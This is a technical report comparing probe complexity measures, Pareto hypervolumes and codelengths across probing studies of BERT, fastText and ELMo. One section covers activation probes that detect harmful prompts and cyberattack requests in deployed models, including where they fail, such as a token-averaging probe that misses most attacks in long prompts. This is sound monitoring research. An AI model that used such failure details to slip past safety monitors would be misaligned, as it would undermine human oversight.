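The Pareto hypervolume summarises a frontier in one number. The name comes from problems with many objectives, but with only accuracy and complexity the hypervolume is an area. Let $A(c)$ be the highest accuracy of any probe whose complexity is at most $c$, or 0 if there is no probe that simple. With a maximum complexity of $C$, the normalised hypervolume is

$$\mathrm{PH} = \frac{1}{C}\int_0^C A(c)\,dc$$

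The graph of $A$ is a staircase that jumps at each probe on the frontier. Consider two representations whose probes have these results:

| Representation | Probes (complexity, accuracy) |
|---|---|
| R1 | (0.1, 0.70), (0.3, 0.80), (1.0, 0.90) |
| R2 | (0.2, 0.60), (0.5, 0.95) |

If the maximum complexity is 1, the areas are

$$\text{R1}:\; 0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.700$$

$$\text{R2}:\; 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.655$$

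If the maximum is 3, each staircase continues at its highest accuracy for another 2 units, and dividing by 3 gives

$$\text{R1}:\; \frac{0.700 + 2 \times 0.90}{3} = 0.833 \qquad \text{R2}:\; \frac{0.655 + 2 \times 0.95}{3} = 0.852$$

R1 is ahead with a cap of 1 and R2 with a cap of 3, and the order changes at 1.9. As the cap grows, the normalised area approaches the accuracy of the best probe, which is 0.90 for R1 and 0.95 for R2. Raising the cap therefore implicitly gives more weight to the best accuracy a representation reaches and less to its accuracy with simple probes.

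The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues had to cap it, using 400 for the labelling tasks and 700 for parsing. They recommend showing the curves along with the hypervolumes, because reporting hypervolumes alone would again reduce the analysis to a single number.

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation know this problem well. They measure hypervolume from a reference point, which sets the worst value that counts for each objective. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example in which moving the reference point reverses the ranking of two sets of solutions. With the reference point at (6, 6), the first set scores 11 and the second 19. With it at (11, 11), the first scores 96 and the second 94.

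According to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), a common convention when the true frontier is unknown is to put the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the joint frontier of everything being compared. The paper's formula uses a margin of a tenth of the range. The joint frontier of R1 and R2 runs from 0.1 to 0.5 in complexity and from 0.70 to 0.95 in accuracy, so the formula caps complexity at 0.54 and counts only accuracy above 0.675. R1 then scores 0.035 and R2 scores 0.011.

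Under this rule the researcher no longer makes the decision, but the result now depends on what else is in the comparison. Suppose a third representation has a single probe with complexity 3 and accuracy 0.96. The cap moves to 3.29, and R2 leads R1 by 0.77 to 0.61, although R1 and R2 have not changed.

The scale of the axis can also change whether R1 or R2 leads. On a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 3, the normalised areas are 0.80 for R1 and 0.66 for R2, so R1 leads again even with the cap at 3. A single unusual probe can also change the area substantially. With a cap of 1, adding a probe with complexity 0.05 and accuracy 0.85 to R1 raises its area from 0.700 to 0.808. Fromer, Graff and Coley (2023) likewise found that outliers on the frontier made hypervolumes noisy in their study of drug candidates, *Pareto Optimization to Accelerate Multi-Objective Virtual Screening*.

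Under any of these choices, a frontier that is never below another and is above it somewhere in the measured range has the larger hypervolume. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) call this property strict monotonicity with respect to set dominance in *The Hypervolume Indicator*. A larger hypervolume doesn't prove dominance, because the curves may cross. But a frontier with a smaller hypervolume can't dominate the other, so hypervolume can be used to check one of the main claims in *Pareto Probing*.

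### Part-of-speech labelling

The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech labelling, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm. The last row instead gives the accuracy, on the same scale, of the lookup table that assigns each word its most common tag.

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
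| fastText | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| One-hot | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Lookup table | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

fastText, which ignores context, beats BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that these experiments give no reason to think that BERT contains more syntactic information. They also found that MLPs with little capacity to memorise were as accurate as MLPs with a great deal. The frontiers were therefore almost flat, and there was hardly any trade-off to study. They blame the task, since the identity of the word settles most of the labels.

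Pimentel and colleagues write that fastText and one-hot vectors "Pareto-dominate" BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with higher accuracy at any complexity. The hypervolumes are consistent with this for fastText but not for one-hot vectors. If the one-hot frontier were above BERT's everywhere, its hypervolume would be larger, but it is smaller in all five languages, by only 0.01 in Basque but by 0.03 in Turkish.

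The sentence makes sense if it refers to one-hot vectors and fastText together. Pimentel and colleagues call the representations that appear on the joint frontier "Pareto dominant". In English, they report that one-hot vectors are at the simple end of this frontier and ALBERT is at the complex end. Similarly, in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors may beat BERT among the simplest probes, while fastText beats it everywhere else. On this reading, BERT contributes nothing to the joint frontier, but one-hot vectors alone do not dominate BERT.

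Even the lead of one-hot vectors among simple probes depends on how the researcher measures complexity, because the nuclear norm leaves out the vectors, which train along with $W$ and can store a tag for every word. With 17 tags and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a table of tags holds about 82,000 bits, and the complexity axis includes none of them. BERT's vectors stay fixed, so a linear probe on BERT has to store everything it learns in $W$.

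The hypervolumes fit this explanation. In every language, the one-hot hypervolume is 1 to 3 points below the lookup table's accuracy, as it would be if the frontier jumped almost immediately to that accuracy and stayed there. Training can produce that jump while keeping the nuclear norm close to zero by enlarging the vectors and shrinking $W$.

A consistent count would multiply the trained vectors by $W$ and take the nuclear norm of the product. That product is the matrix a linear probe would apply to textbook one-hot vectors. Counting this way would move the one-hot probes to the right on the plot, though the published results do not show how far. The finding about fastText would not change, because its vectors are fixed like BERT's.

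### Dependency parsing

Pimentel and colleagues responded to the flat frontiers by proposing a harder task, dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find every word's head. To measure memorisation, they shuffled the heads within each sentence, so that the random labels no longer formed a tree. This produced frontiers that rise with complexity, and the hypervolumes are much further apart:

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
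|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| One-hot | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

In English, ALBERT also scored 0.57 and RoBERTa 0.54. Pimentel and colleagues take the results as evidence that contextual representations encode much more syntax than the others. The results clearly support this in Basque, English and Finnish, where BERT leads fastText by 0.10 to 0.17. But BERT leads by 0.04 in Turkish and is slightly behind in Marathi.

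Part of BERT's advantage may come from word order. Pimentel and colleagues took an existing parser and removed the recurrent network that processed the sentence in sequence. Without it, the parser can use word order only if the word vectors encode it, and fixed word vectors do not. In "the dog chased the cat", both tokens of "the" have the same fastText vector, so the parser gives them the same head and gets at least one wrong, since one should attach to "dog" and the other to "cat". BERT's vectors for the two tokens can differ even if BERT has learned no grammar, because its input includes each word's position. An untrained network on top of word vectors, like the one Hewitt and Liang used, would be a stricter baseline because it adds information about word order without having learned any syntax.

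One-hot vectors score lower than random vectors in all five languages, even though both identify the word, probably because one-hot vectors are trained along with the probe. The complexity measure here is a memorisation test, the probe's accuracy on shuffled labels. One-hot vectors can adapt to those labels too, which makes the probe look more complex, and they may also overfit on the real task. The test therefore includes some of the learning that the nuclear norm leaves out.

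When Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear parsers by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors were again the best choice for very simple probes. Linear probes had done almost as well as MLPs on the labelling tasks, but the linear parsers could not match the MLPs, so parsing leaves more room for a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

Accuracy on shuffled labels cannot exceed 1, so these hypervolumes need no arbitrary cap, but they cannot reach 1 because even a probe that ignores its input gets some shuffled labels right. In part-of-speech labelling, if the most common tag covers 17% of the words, a probe that always predicts it has a complexity of 0.17. The area to the left of that point is empty, so a flat frontier at 95% accuracy would have a hypervolume of 0.95 × 0.83 = 0.79. Fewer training examples also make shuffled labels easier to fit, which raises every probe's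 complexity. Comparing hypervolumes between languages is therefore risky, because their treebanks differ greatly in size.

### Subnetwork probes

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) uses a frontier to compare two kinds of probe on BERT. One adds an MLP on top of the network. The other, a subnetwork probe, searches for a subset of BERT's weights that performs the task when the other weights are set to zero, and trains a simple classification head on the output at the same time.

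The search has to choose between keeping and removing each weight, which gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues therefore give each weight $\phi_i$ a random mask $Z_i$ between 0 and 1, with a trainable parameter $\theta_i$ that makes values near 0 or 1 more likely. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[\text{loss of the network with weights } \phi_i Z_i\big] + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected share of non-zero masks})$$

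Training never changes BERT's weights, but removing some of them changes the vectors that BERT computes, so this is not a probe on frozen representations in the usual sense. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) also uses this method and rounds each mask to 0 or 1 after training.

The complexity axis is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe, on a logarithmic scale. A mask takes one bit. To vary the complexity, Cao and colleagues let one mask control many weights at once. They count 72 matrices of 768 × 768 weights in BERT:

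| Each mask controls | Masks, and therefore bits |
|---|---|
| A whole matrix | 72 |
| A column of 768 weights (one neuron) | 55,296 |
| A single weight | about 42 million |

The competing MLP probe has one hidden layer, and its two weight matrices limit the rank to a value $r$ between 1 and 768. It has $2 \times 768 \times r$ weights. Because the number of bits per weight depends on the precision, Cao and colleagues plotted results for both 1 bit, which they regard as overly optimistic, and 32 bits.

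The subnetwork probe Pareto-dominated the MLP probe on part-of-speech tagging, parsing and named entity recognition. It was more accurate at every complexity, even when the MLP's weights took only 1 bit each. On part-of-speech tagging and parsing, it achieved high accuracy with 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

The bits on this axis do not include the classification head, which for part-of-speech tagging is a linear layer with 768 × 17 = 13,056 weights. Counting the head for both probes would not change which is more accurate. But even at 1 bit per weight, the smallest subnetwork probe would take 13,128 bits instead of the 72 for its masks, and the smallest MLP probe would take 14,592 instead of 1,536.

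The head alone, with no masks and no MLP, is an ordinary linear probe on BERT, and its complexity on this axis is zero. The 72-bit subnetwork probe can reproduce this linear probe by keeping every matrix, so its good result may partly reflect how well a linear probe does. A low-rank MLP passes only a few directions of BERT's vector to the head, so it can do worse than no MLP, which is strange for a more complex probe.

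The two probes also have access to different information. The MLP reads only BERT's output, but the subnetwork probe can change the computation in every layer, for example by switching off later layers that would lose information about parts of speech. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their probe benefits from using the whole model.

They also ran both probes on BERT with random weights, where a good probe should fail. The probes had their default sizes, with one mask per neuron for the subnetwork and full rank for the MLP. The scores below are accuracy for part-of-speech tagging, labelled attachment (the share of words with the right head and label) for parsing, and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for named entities. "Encoder reset" means that only the word embeddings kept their trained values.

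| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

Cao and colleagues summarise the results as the subnetwork probe having higher accuracy than the MLP on trained models and lower accuracy on random ones. The claim about trained models holds for all three tasks. On the random models, the subnetwork probe scored lower in only three of the six comparisons, and the difference was large only for named entities with everything reset. On part-of-speech tagging, it scored slightly higher than the MLP on the random networks. Earlier work that they cite used masks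 to teach a trained network new tasks, so a probe with 55,296 masks can learn something by itself.

### Polynomial probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build a frontier from one probe that can stop partway through its calculation. They use it to detect harmful prompts from a language model's activations. The probe averages the activation vectors of all the tokens in a prompt into one vector $z$ and computes a polynomial:

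$$P_n(z) = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r^{[k]}\big(u_r^{[k]\top} z\big)^k$$

Stopping at $n = 1$ gives a linear probe. The second term adds squares of weighted sums of the vector's numbers, which can represent products of two of those numbers. In the earlier example with $a$ and $b$, the property "exactly one of them is 1" equals $a + b - 2ab$. A linear probe cannot compute this, but a polynomial probe with $n = 2$ can, because $4ab = (a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2$.

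Training adds one term at a time and keeps the earlier terms fixed, so one probe with $n = 5$ contains five usable classifiers. When Oldfield and colleagues trained all the terms together instead, evaluating only the first few gave unreliable results. However, keeping the earlier terms fixed may produce classifiers that fall short of the true frontier. The three-term classifier, for example, is the best extension of the two-term classifier that training found, and a probe trained with three terms from the start might do better.

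The horizontal axis is the number of terms the probe evaluates. With $R = 64$, the setting in the main experiments, and vectors of 5,000 numbers, the linear part has 5,001 weights and each later term adds 64 × 5,001 = 320,064. The second point therefore has 65 times as many weights as the first, while the fifth has only about four times as many as the second.

Oldfield and colleagues tested four language models on WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to evade detection. The table gives F1 scores on the test data as percentages, for the layer that did best on validation data:

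| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, five terms | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the MLP on all four models, but its lead over the linear probe ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points. The scores are averages over five random seeds, but averaging does not remove the uncertainty that comes from a test set of about 1,700 prompts. Oldfield and colleagues note that adding terms often failed to improve performance steadily. When adding a term lowers the score, the larger probe is not on the frontier. However, they report gains of up to 10% over linear probes for particular categories of harmful prompt.

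### Running cost instead of complexity

Oldfield and colleagues also use the polynomial as a cascade, which evaluates the linear part first and continues only if the result is uncertain. Suppose the linear part is enough for 99% of prompts and the rest go through all five terms. With vectors of 5,000 numbers, the whole probe has about 1.29 million weights, but the average prompt uses only about 17,800 of them. The cascade therefore takes little compute to run, but what it can learn from its training data depends on all 1.29 million weights. Their plots of the cascade show the average number of weights used per prompt, so they describe the compute needed to run it.

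Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this trade-off in a deployed system. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with language models that classify the same prompts. They plotted running cost against a weighted error rate, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks because attacks are rare.

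| Classifier | Weighted error, % | Long prompts with attacks missed, % | Long harmless prompts flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Attention probe | 3.53 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Selected probe | 2.64 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 2.04 | 6.06 | 0.7 |

The two linear probes have the same trained weights. One averages the scores of all the tokens, and the other computes a moving average and takes its highest value. They are equally complex by any measure of the weights, but on long prompts one misses nearly all the attacks and the other misses almost none. The selected probe, which was trained only on short prompts, splits the prompt into short overlapping windows, computes a weighted average of the scores in each, and takes the highest average.

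The three probes in Kramár and colleagues' main cost plot form a single column because they cost almost the same to run, even though their designs differ considerably. All three are more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model because they use activations that have already been computed. The frontier consists mostly of combinations in which a probe handles the clear cases and passes uncertain prompts to a language model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain prompts gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Most of the points have overlapping confidence intervals, so Kramár and colleagues advise caution about their order.

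A language model used as the classifier doesn't belong on a complexity frontier, because it has so many parameters that its success would reveal nothing about the activations under study. Complexity matters when a probe's accuracy is used as evidence about a representation. A company that wants to stop attacks needs only the classifier's output, so it cares about running cost, not whether the classifier found the information in the activations or learned the task by itself.

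Running cost also excludes the cost of training. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe directly on long prompts, its error was 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's. Training it cost 22 times as much, but this would barely change its position on the cost axis. They also trained each design with 100 random seeds and chose the best on validation data before measuring the test error. Researchers could take the same precaution against lucky probes when building a complexity frontier.

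The two kinds of frontier also have different shapes between the measured points. A service that sends half of its prompts to one classifier and half to another gets the average of their costs and error rates, and by varying the split it can reach any point on the straight line between them. Choosing at random between two probes does not average their complexity, because the combined classifier contains both. A complexity frontier should therefore be drawn as a staircase, since straight lines between its points would imply accuracies that no trained probe has reached at those complexities.

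### A frontier compared with a codelength

When curves cross, a frontier does not show which option is better, whereas a codelength always does. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, argues for using description length, which gives a single number. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a dataset, and its users normally plot each formula's error against its complexity. Desmond objects that all the formulas on the frontier count as equally good, so researchers need another rule to choose one, and that changing the definition of complexity changes which formulas are on the frontier. Description length measures a formula and its errors in the same unit and ranks all the candidates.

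His ranking still depends on which operations the researcher allows, because they affect the length of a formula. For example, $\tan x$ is shorter if tangent is allowed than if it has to be written as $\sin x / \cos x$. Similarly, a probe's codelength depends on the choice of prior.

The codelength of a two-part code is a weighted sum of the two objectives. If the probe takes $K$ bits to describe and its errors take $e$ bits per label, the total for $n$ labels is

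$$L = K + n\,e$$

The number of labels acts as the weight on errors. A researcher who uses hypervolume sets the balance through the cap, which has no natural value, but here it follows from the size of the dataset. The drawback is that a weighted sum can miss part of the frontier, as Fromer and colleagues point out. Suppose that there are three probes on one representation:

| Probe | $K$, bits | $e$, bits per label | $L$ for 1,000 labels | $L$ for 2,000 labels | $L$ for 5,000 labels |
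|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1.0 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 5,200 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1,700 | 2,400 | 4,500 |
| C | 1,400 | 0.4 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 3,400 |

All three probes are on the frontier, since each step from A to C adds complexity and reduces errors. But B never has the shortest code, because A's is shorter below 2,000 labels and C's is shorter above that. On a plot of $e$ against $K$, B lies above the straight line from A to C, so no weighting of the two objectives can select it. A researcher who reports only the shortest code would not see that a moderately complex probe can reduce errors by 30%.

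Which of two representations has the shorter code may also depend on the number of labels, with one shorter at 1,000 labels and the other at 100,000. A plot of $K$ against $e$ shows both cases at once. Voita and Titov's variational code already separates the bits for the probe from the bits for its errors. By training probes with different weights on the probe's bits, a researcher could plot a frontier with both axes in bits. The researcher could then use it to compute the codelength for any number of labels, provided that $K$ and $e$ do not change much as the dataset grows.

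## Do complexity measures rank representations the same way?

Complexity measures usually rank two representations the same way when one is much better than the other, but they often disagree when the two are close. Many comparisons that matter to researchers who use probes are close, such as BERT against fastText on part-of-speech labelling, or one layer of a network against the next.

### Nuclear norm, rank and shuffled labels

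*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel and colleagues) reports hypervolumes (areas under the frontier, up to a maximum complexity) for nuclear norm, rank and label-shuffled complexity, all on the same five languages and both labelling tasks. It puts most of the rank results in an appendix because their trend was similar to that of the nuclear norm, and it does not calculate how often the measures agree. This report calculates the differences, counts and correlations below from the published hypervolumes.

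This table shows BERT's hypervolume minus fastText's, so a negative number means that fastText is ahead:

| Task | Measure | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Nuclear norm | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Part of speech | Rank | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Part of speech | Shuffled labels | +0.01 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
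| Arc labels | Nuclear norm | +0.03 | +0.13 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Arc labels | Rank | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Arc labels | Shuffled labels | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

On part-of-speech labelling, the three measures agree only in English, where BERT leads, and in Turkish, where fastText leads. On arc labelling, BERT leads or ties in every comparison.

These disagreements affect the study's most surprising claim, that simple fastText word vectors beat BERT on part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. By nuclear norm, fastText has the larger hypervolume in all three languages. By rank, BERT has the larger hypervolume in Basque and Finnish, so fastText's frontier cannot be above BERT's everywhere in those languages. With shuffled labels, fastText leads in Marathi and Turkish. Turkish is the only language where fastText leads by all three measures.

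Many of the gaps are tiny, though, and the hypervolumes are given to two decimals without error bars. If we ignore gaps of 0.02 or less, BERT and fastText swap places only on Marathi parts of speech, where BERT leads by 0.04 when complexity is measured by rank and trails by 0.07 when it is measured with shuffled labels. This is probably because the Marathi treebank has only about 4,000 words. Even a modest probe on BERT can memorise shuffled labels for so few tokens, so it counts as complex. A probe on fastText can't, because fastText gives every occurrence of a word the same vector.

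Kendall's tau measures how far two whole rankings agree. Four representations make six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by six. For Basque part-of-speech labelling, the rankings are:

| Measure | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | fastText (0.86) | BERT (0.85) | One-hot (0.84) | Random (0.58) |
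| Rank | BERT (0.78) | fastText (0.76) | One-hot (0.74) | Random (0.53) |
| Shuffled labels | BERT (0.71) | fastText (0.70) | Random (0.63) | One-hot (0.57) |

Nuclear norm and rank differ only in how they order BERT and fastText, so their tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Nuclear norm and shuffled labels also differ in how they order one-hot and random vectors, so their tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Rank and shuffled labels differ only in how they order one-hot and random vectors, so their tau is 0.67. With only four representations, these values are weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated rankings would have a tau of 0.67 or more about one time in six.

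The ten combinations of task and language give 60 pairs, which is a better basis for comparison:

| Measures compared | Same order | Opposite order | Tied by at least one measure | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm and rank | 57 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Nuclear norm and shuffled labels | 46 | 10 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Rank and shuffled labels | 48 | 9 | 3 | 0.65 |

Nuclear norm and rank should agree closely, since researchers use nuclear norm as a substitute for rank. They order BERT and fastText differently in two cases, Basque and Finnish parts of speech.

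When shuffled labels are compared with either of the other measures, seven of the reversals are between one-hot and random vectors. One-hot vectors have the larger hypervolume in all ten cases with both nuclear norm and rank. With shuffled labels, they have the larger hypervolume in two cases, tie in one and have the smaller in seven, sometimes by a wide margin. On Marathi arc labelling, their hypervolume is 0.63 against 0.59 for random vectors with nuclear norm, but 0.28 against 0.45 with shuffled labels. One cause is that one-hot vectors are trained along with the probe, which only the shuffled-label measure reflects.

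Another possible cause is the type of probe. The shuffled-label hypervolumes come from MLPs with zero to five hidden layers, and the others come from linear probes. A linear probe usually cannot learn the tags of thousands of words from random vectors, but a large MLP can, so random vectors benefit from the change to MLPs whatever the complexity measure. A researcher could separate the two causes by also training the linear probes on shuffled labels and plotting the same probes against all three measures.

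For English, the published results also include ALBERT and RoBERTa. ALBERT comes first on both tasks with all three measures, but RoBERTa's position varies:

| English task | Measure | BERT | RoBERTa | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Nuclear norm | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Part of speech | Rank | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Part of speech | Shuffled labels | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Arc labels | Nuclear norm | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
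| Arc labels | Rank | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Arc labels | Shuffled labels | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

RoBERTa does about as well as BERT by rank and shuffled labels but clearly worse by nuclear norm. This could happen if the useful directions in RoBERTa's vectors have a smaller scale than those in BERT's, because a probe would then need larger weights to read them, which would increase its nuclear norm but not its rank. Probing standardised vectors would test this explanation.

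### Accuracy, selectivity and codelength on ELMo

Researchers have compared the first two contextual layers of ELMo on English part-of-speech labelling by several measures. Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy and selectivity, and Voita and Titov measured codelength:

| Probe | Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Accuracy, % | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1 |
| Linear | Selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
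| MLP, one hidden layer | Accuracy, % | 97.3 | 97.0 | 1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Selectivity | 4.5 | 8.8 | 2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Variational code, kbits | 85 | 103 | 1 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Online code, kbits | 96 | 115 | 1 |

With the linear probe, layer 2 is 0.6 points less accurate than layer 1 on the real task but 6.0 points less accurate on the control task (65.2% against 71.2%). Selectivity is real-task accuracy minus control-task accuracy, so layer 2 has higher selectivity because its vectors make memorising harder rather than tagging easier.

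Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input. A probe on layer 1 may therefore get many tags right by recognising the word, while a probe on layer 2 must rely more on what the network has computed. They offer this as an alternative to the view that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, and they leave the question open.

They also write that all probes are more selective on layer 2 for both tasks, but their table has an exception. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2, although the MLP's rises from −1.0 to 1.4.

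The measures also disagree within Voita and Titov's results, so the disagreement doesn't come from the two studies using different probes and measuring accuracy on different sentences. Voita and Titov report accuracy on the control task, so selectivity with their default probe is 97.5 − 91.9 = 5.6 for layer 1 and 97.3 − 89.4 = 7.9 for layer 2. They published the same figures for ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. In all ten, layer 1 is more accurate and has shorter codes of both kinds, while layer 2 is more selective.

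The order of the layers depends on whether the researcher compares the real task with a control task, not on whether the measure uses accuracy or bits. Subtracting the real task's variational codelength from the control task's gives 470 − 85 = 385 kbits for layer 1 and 612 − 103 = 509 kbits for layer 2, so layer 2 leads in bits as well.

A control task measures what a probe could memorise, whereas the codelength for the real task counts only the bits that this task needed. If a probe on layer 1 succeeds by storing the usual tag of each word, those tags add to its codelength, but the addition can be small. Storing a 4-bit tag for each of the 1,000 most common words takes only 4 kbits, and these words make up a large part of any text. Layer 1's shorter code could therefore still come partly from word recognition, which Hewitt and Liang wanted to discount.

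Conditional probing deals with word identity more directly. In experiments by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, it reduced layer 1's lead over layer 2 from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. This suggests that word identity accounts for some of layer 1's advantage, but it doesn't support ranking layer 2 clearly ahead.

Probe size alone produces a third ranking. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, evaluation by description length treats a property as "more encoded" if a simpler probe can extract it. By that rule, ELMo's input layer would rank first, because it had the smallest of Voita and Titov's pruned probes. But that probe made more than twice as many errors as the others, and the rule makes sense only when the probes compared are about equally accurate.

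### Variational and online codes

Voita and Titov conclude that their two codes agree. They tested both on seven tasks, and each test included ELMo's layer 0, trained layers 1 and 2, and layers with random weights. If we compare layer 0, the two trained layers and the first untrained layer, there are 42 pairs over the seven tasks. The codes put 38 of the pairs in the same order and 4 in the opposite order. All four reversals come from three tasks (codelengths in kbits):

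| Task | Representation | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Trained layer 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Named entities | Trained layer 2 | 30 | 26 |
| Relations | Trained layer 1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Relations | Trained layer 2 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Coreference | Layer 0 | 57.4 | 60 |
| Coreference | Trained layer 2 | 56.8 | 55 |
| Coreference | Untrained layer 1 | 54.5 | 65 |
| Coreference | Untrained layer 2 | 54.3 | 65 |

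In the SemEval relations task, the probe classifies how two phrases are related, for example as an instrument and the person who uses it. For relations and named entities, layer 1 has a shorter variational code than layer 2 but a longer online code. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 for all tasks, but this is true only of the variational code.

Both reversals are small. For named entities, the two online codes compress the labels by factors of 19.8 and 19.9, while the variational codes differ by about 9%. The relations task has only 6,851 training examples, and its online codes differ by about 200 bits. Voita and Titov repeated their control-task experiment with five random seeds but give single results for these tasks, so the order might change if these experiments were repeated.

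The coreference result is more serious, because the two codes lead to opposite conclusions about whether training the network helped. The variational code is shorter for the untrained layer 2, but the online code is shorter for the trained one. On the trained layer, an ordinary probe was 92.2% accurate, and the variational probe only 90.3%. On the untrained layer, both were about 90.4% accurate. The variational method appears to have fitted the trained vectors poorly, which made their variational code longer.

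Sun and colleagues explain that the variational codelength is an upper bound on the quantity of interest, the stochastic complexity, which is the length of the shortest code for the labels that the probe family allows. The value of the bound depends strongly on the prior and on the type of distribution that approximates the weights. If the bound is looser for one representation than for another, it can rank them differently from the stochastic complexity.

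The online code also depends on the training procedure, and neither code was always shorter in Voita and Titov's experiments. Alice could compute both and send the shorter one, with one extra bit to tell Bob which she chose. For coreference, the untrained layer 2 would still have a slightly shorter code than the trained one, at 54.3 kbits against 55. Layer 2 would have the shortest code for named entities, and layer 1 would for relations.

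Even when the two codes rank representations in the same order, the gaps between them can differ in size. Constituent labels take 45% more bits to encode from the untrained layer 1 than from the trained one with the variational code, and 90% more with the online code. Probes learn slowly from untrained networks, as in Zhang and Bowman's experiments, which lengthens the online code.

### Choosing a probe instead of a representation

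Researchers also use these measures to choose a probe for one fixed representation. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity uses random labels. The information gain from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* replaces the representation with random vectors, and is the probe's cross-entropy on those vectors minus its cross-entropy on the real ones.

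They argue that the two are equivalent when selectivity also uses cross-entropy. If the random labels are independent of the representation and have the same entropy as the real ones, the difference between the cross-entropies is

$$H_{\text{control}} - H_{\text{real}} = I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}}$$

Each KL term measures the mismatch between a probe's predictions and the true probabilities. Information gain has an error of the same form, so Zhu and Rudzicz expect the two criteria to select the same probes.

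But Hewitt and Liang's labels are not independent of the representation, because each word type gets one random tag and the vector usually identifies the word. Suppose the tags have an entropy of 4 bits and a good probe on the real task needs 0.2 bits per tag. With independent random labels, the control probe needs 4 bits, and the difference of 3.8 bits is close to the mutual information. With one random tag per word type, a control probe that recognises every word needs almost 0 bits, and the difference is about −0.2 bits. The derivation therefore applies to labels shuffled over tokens, but not to the original control task.

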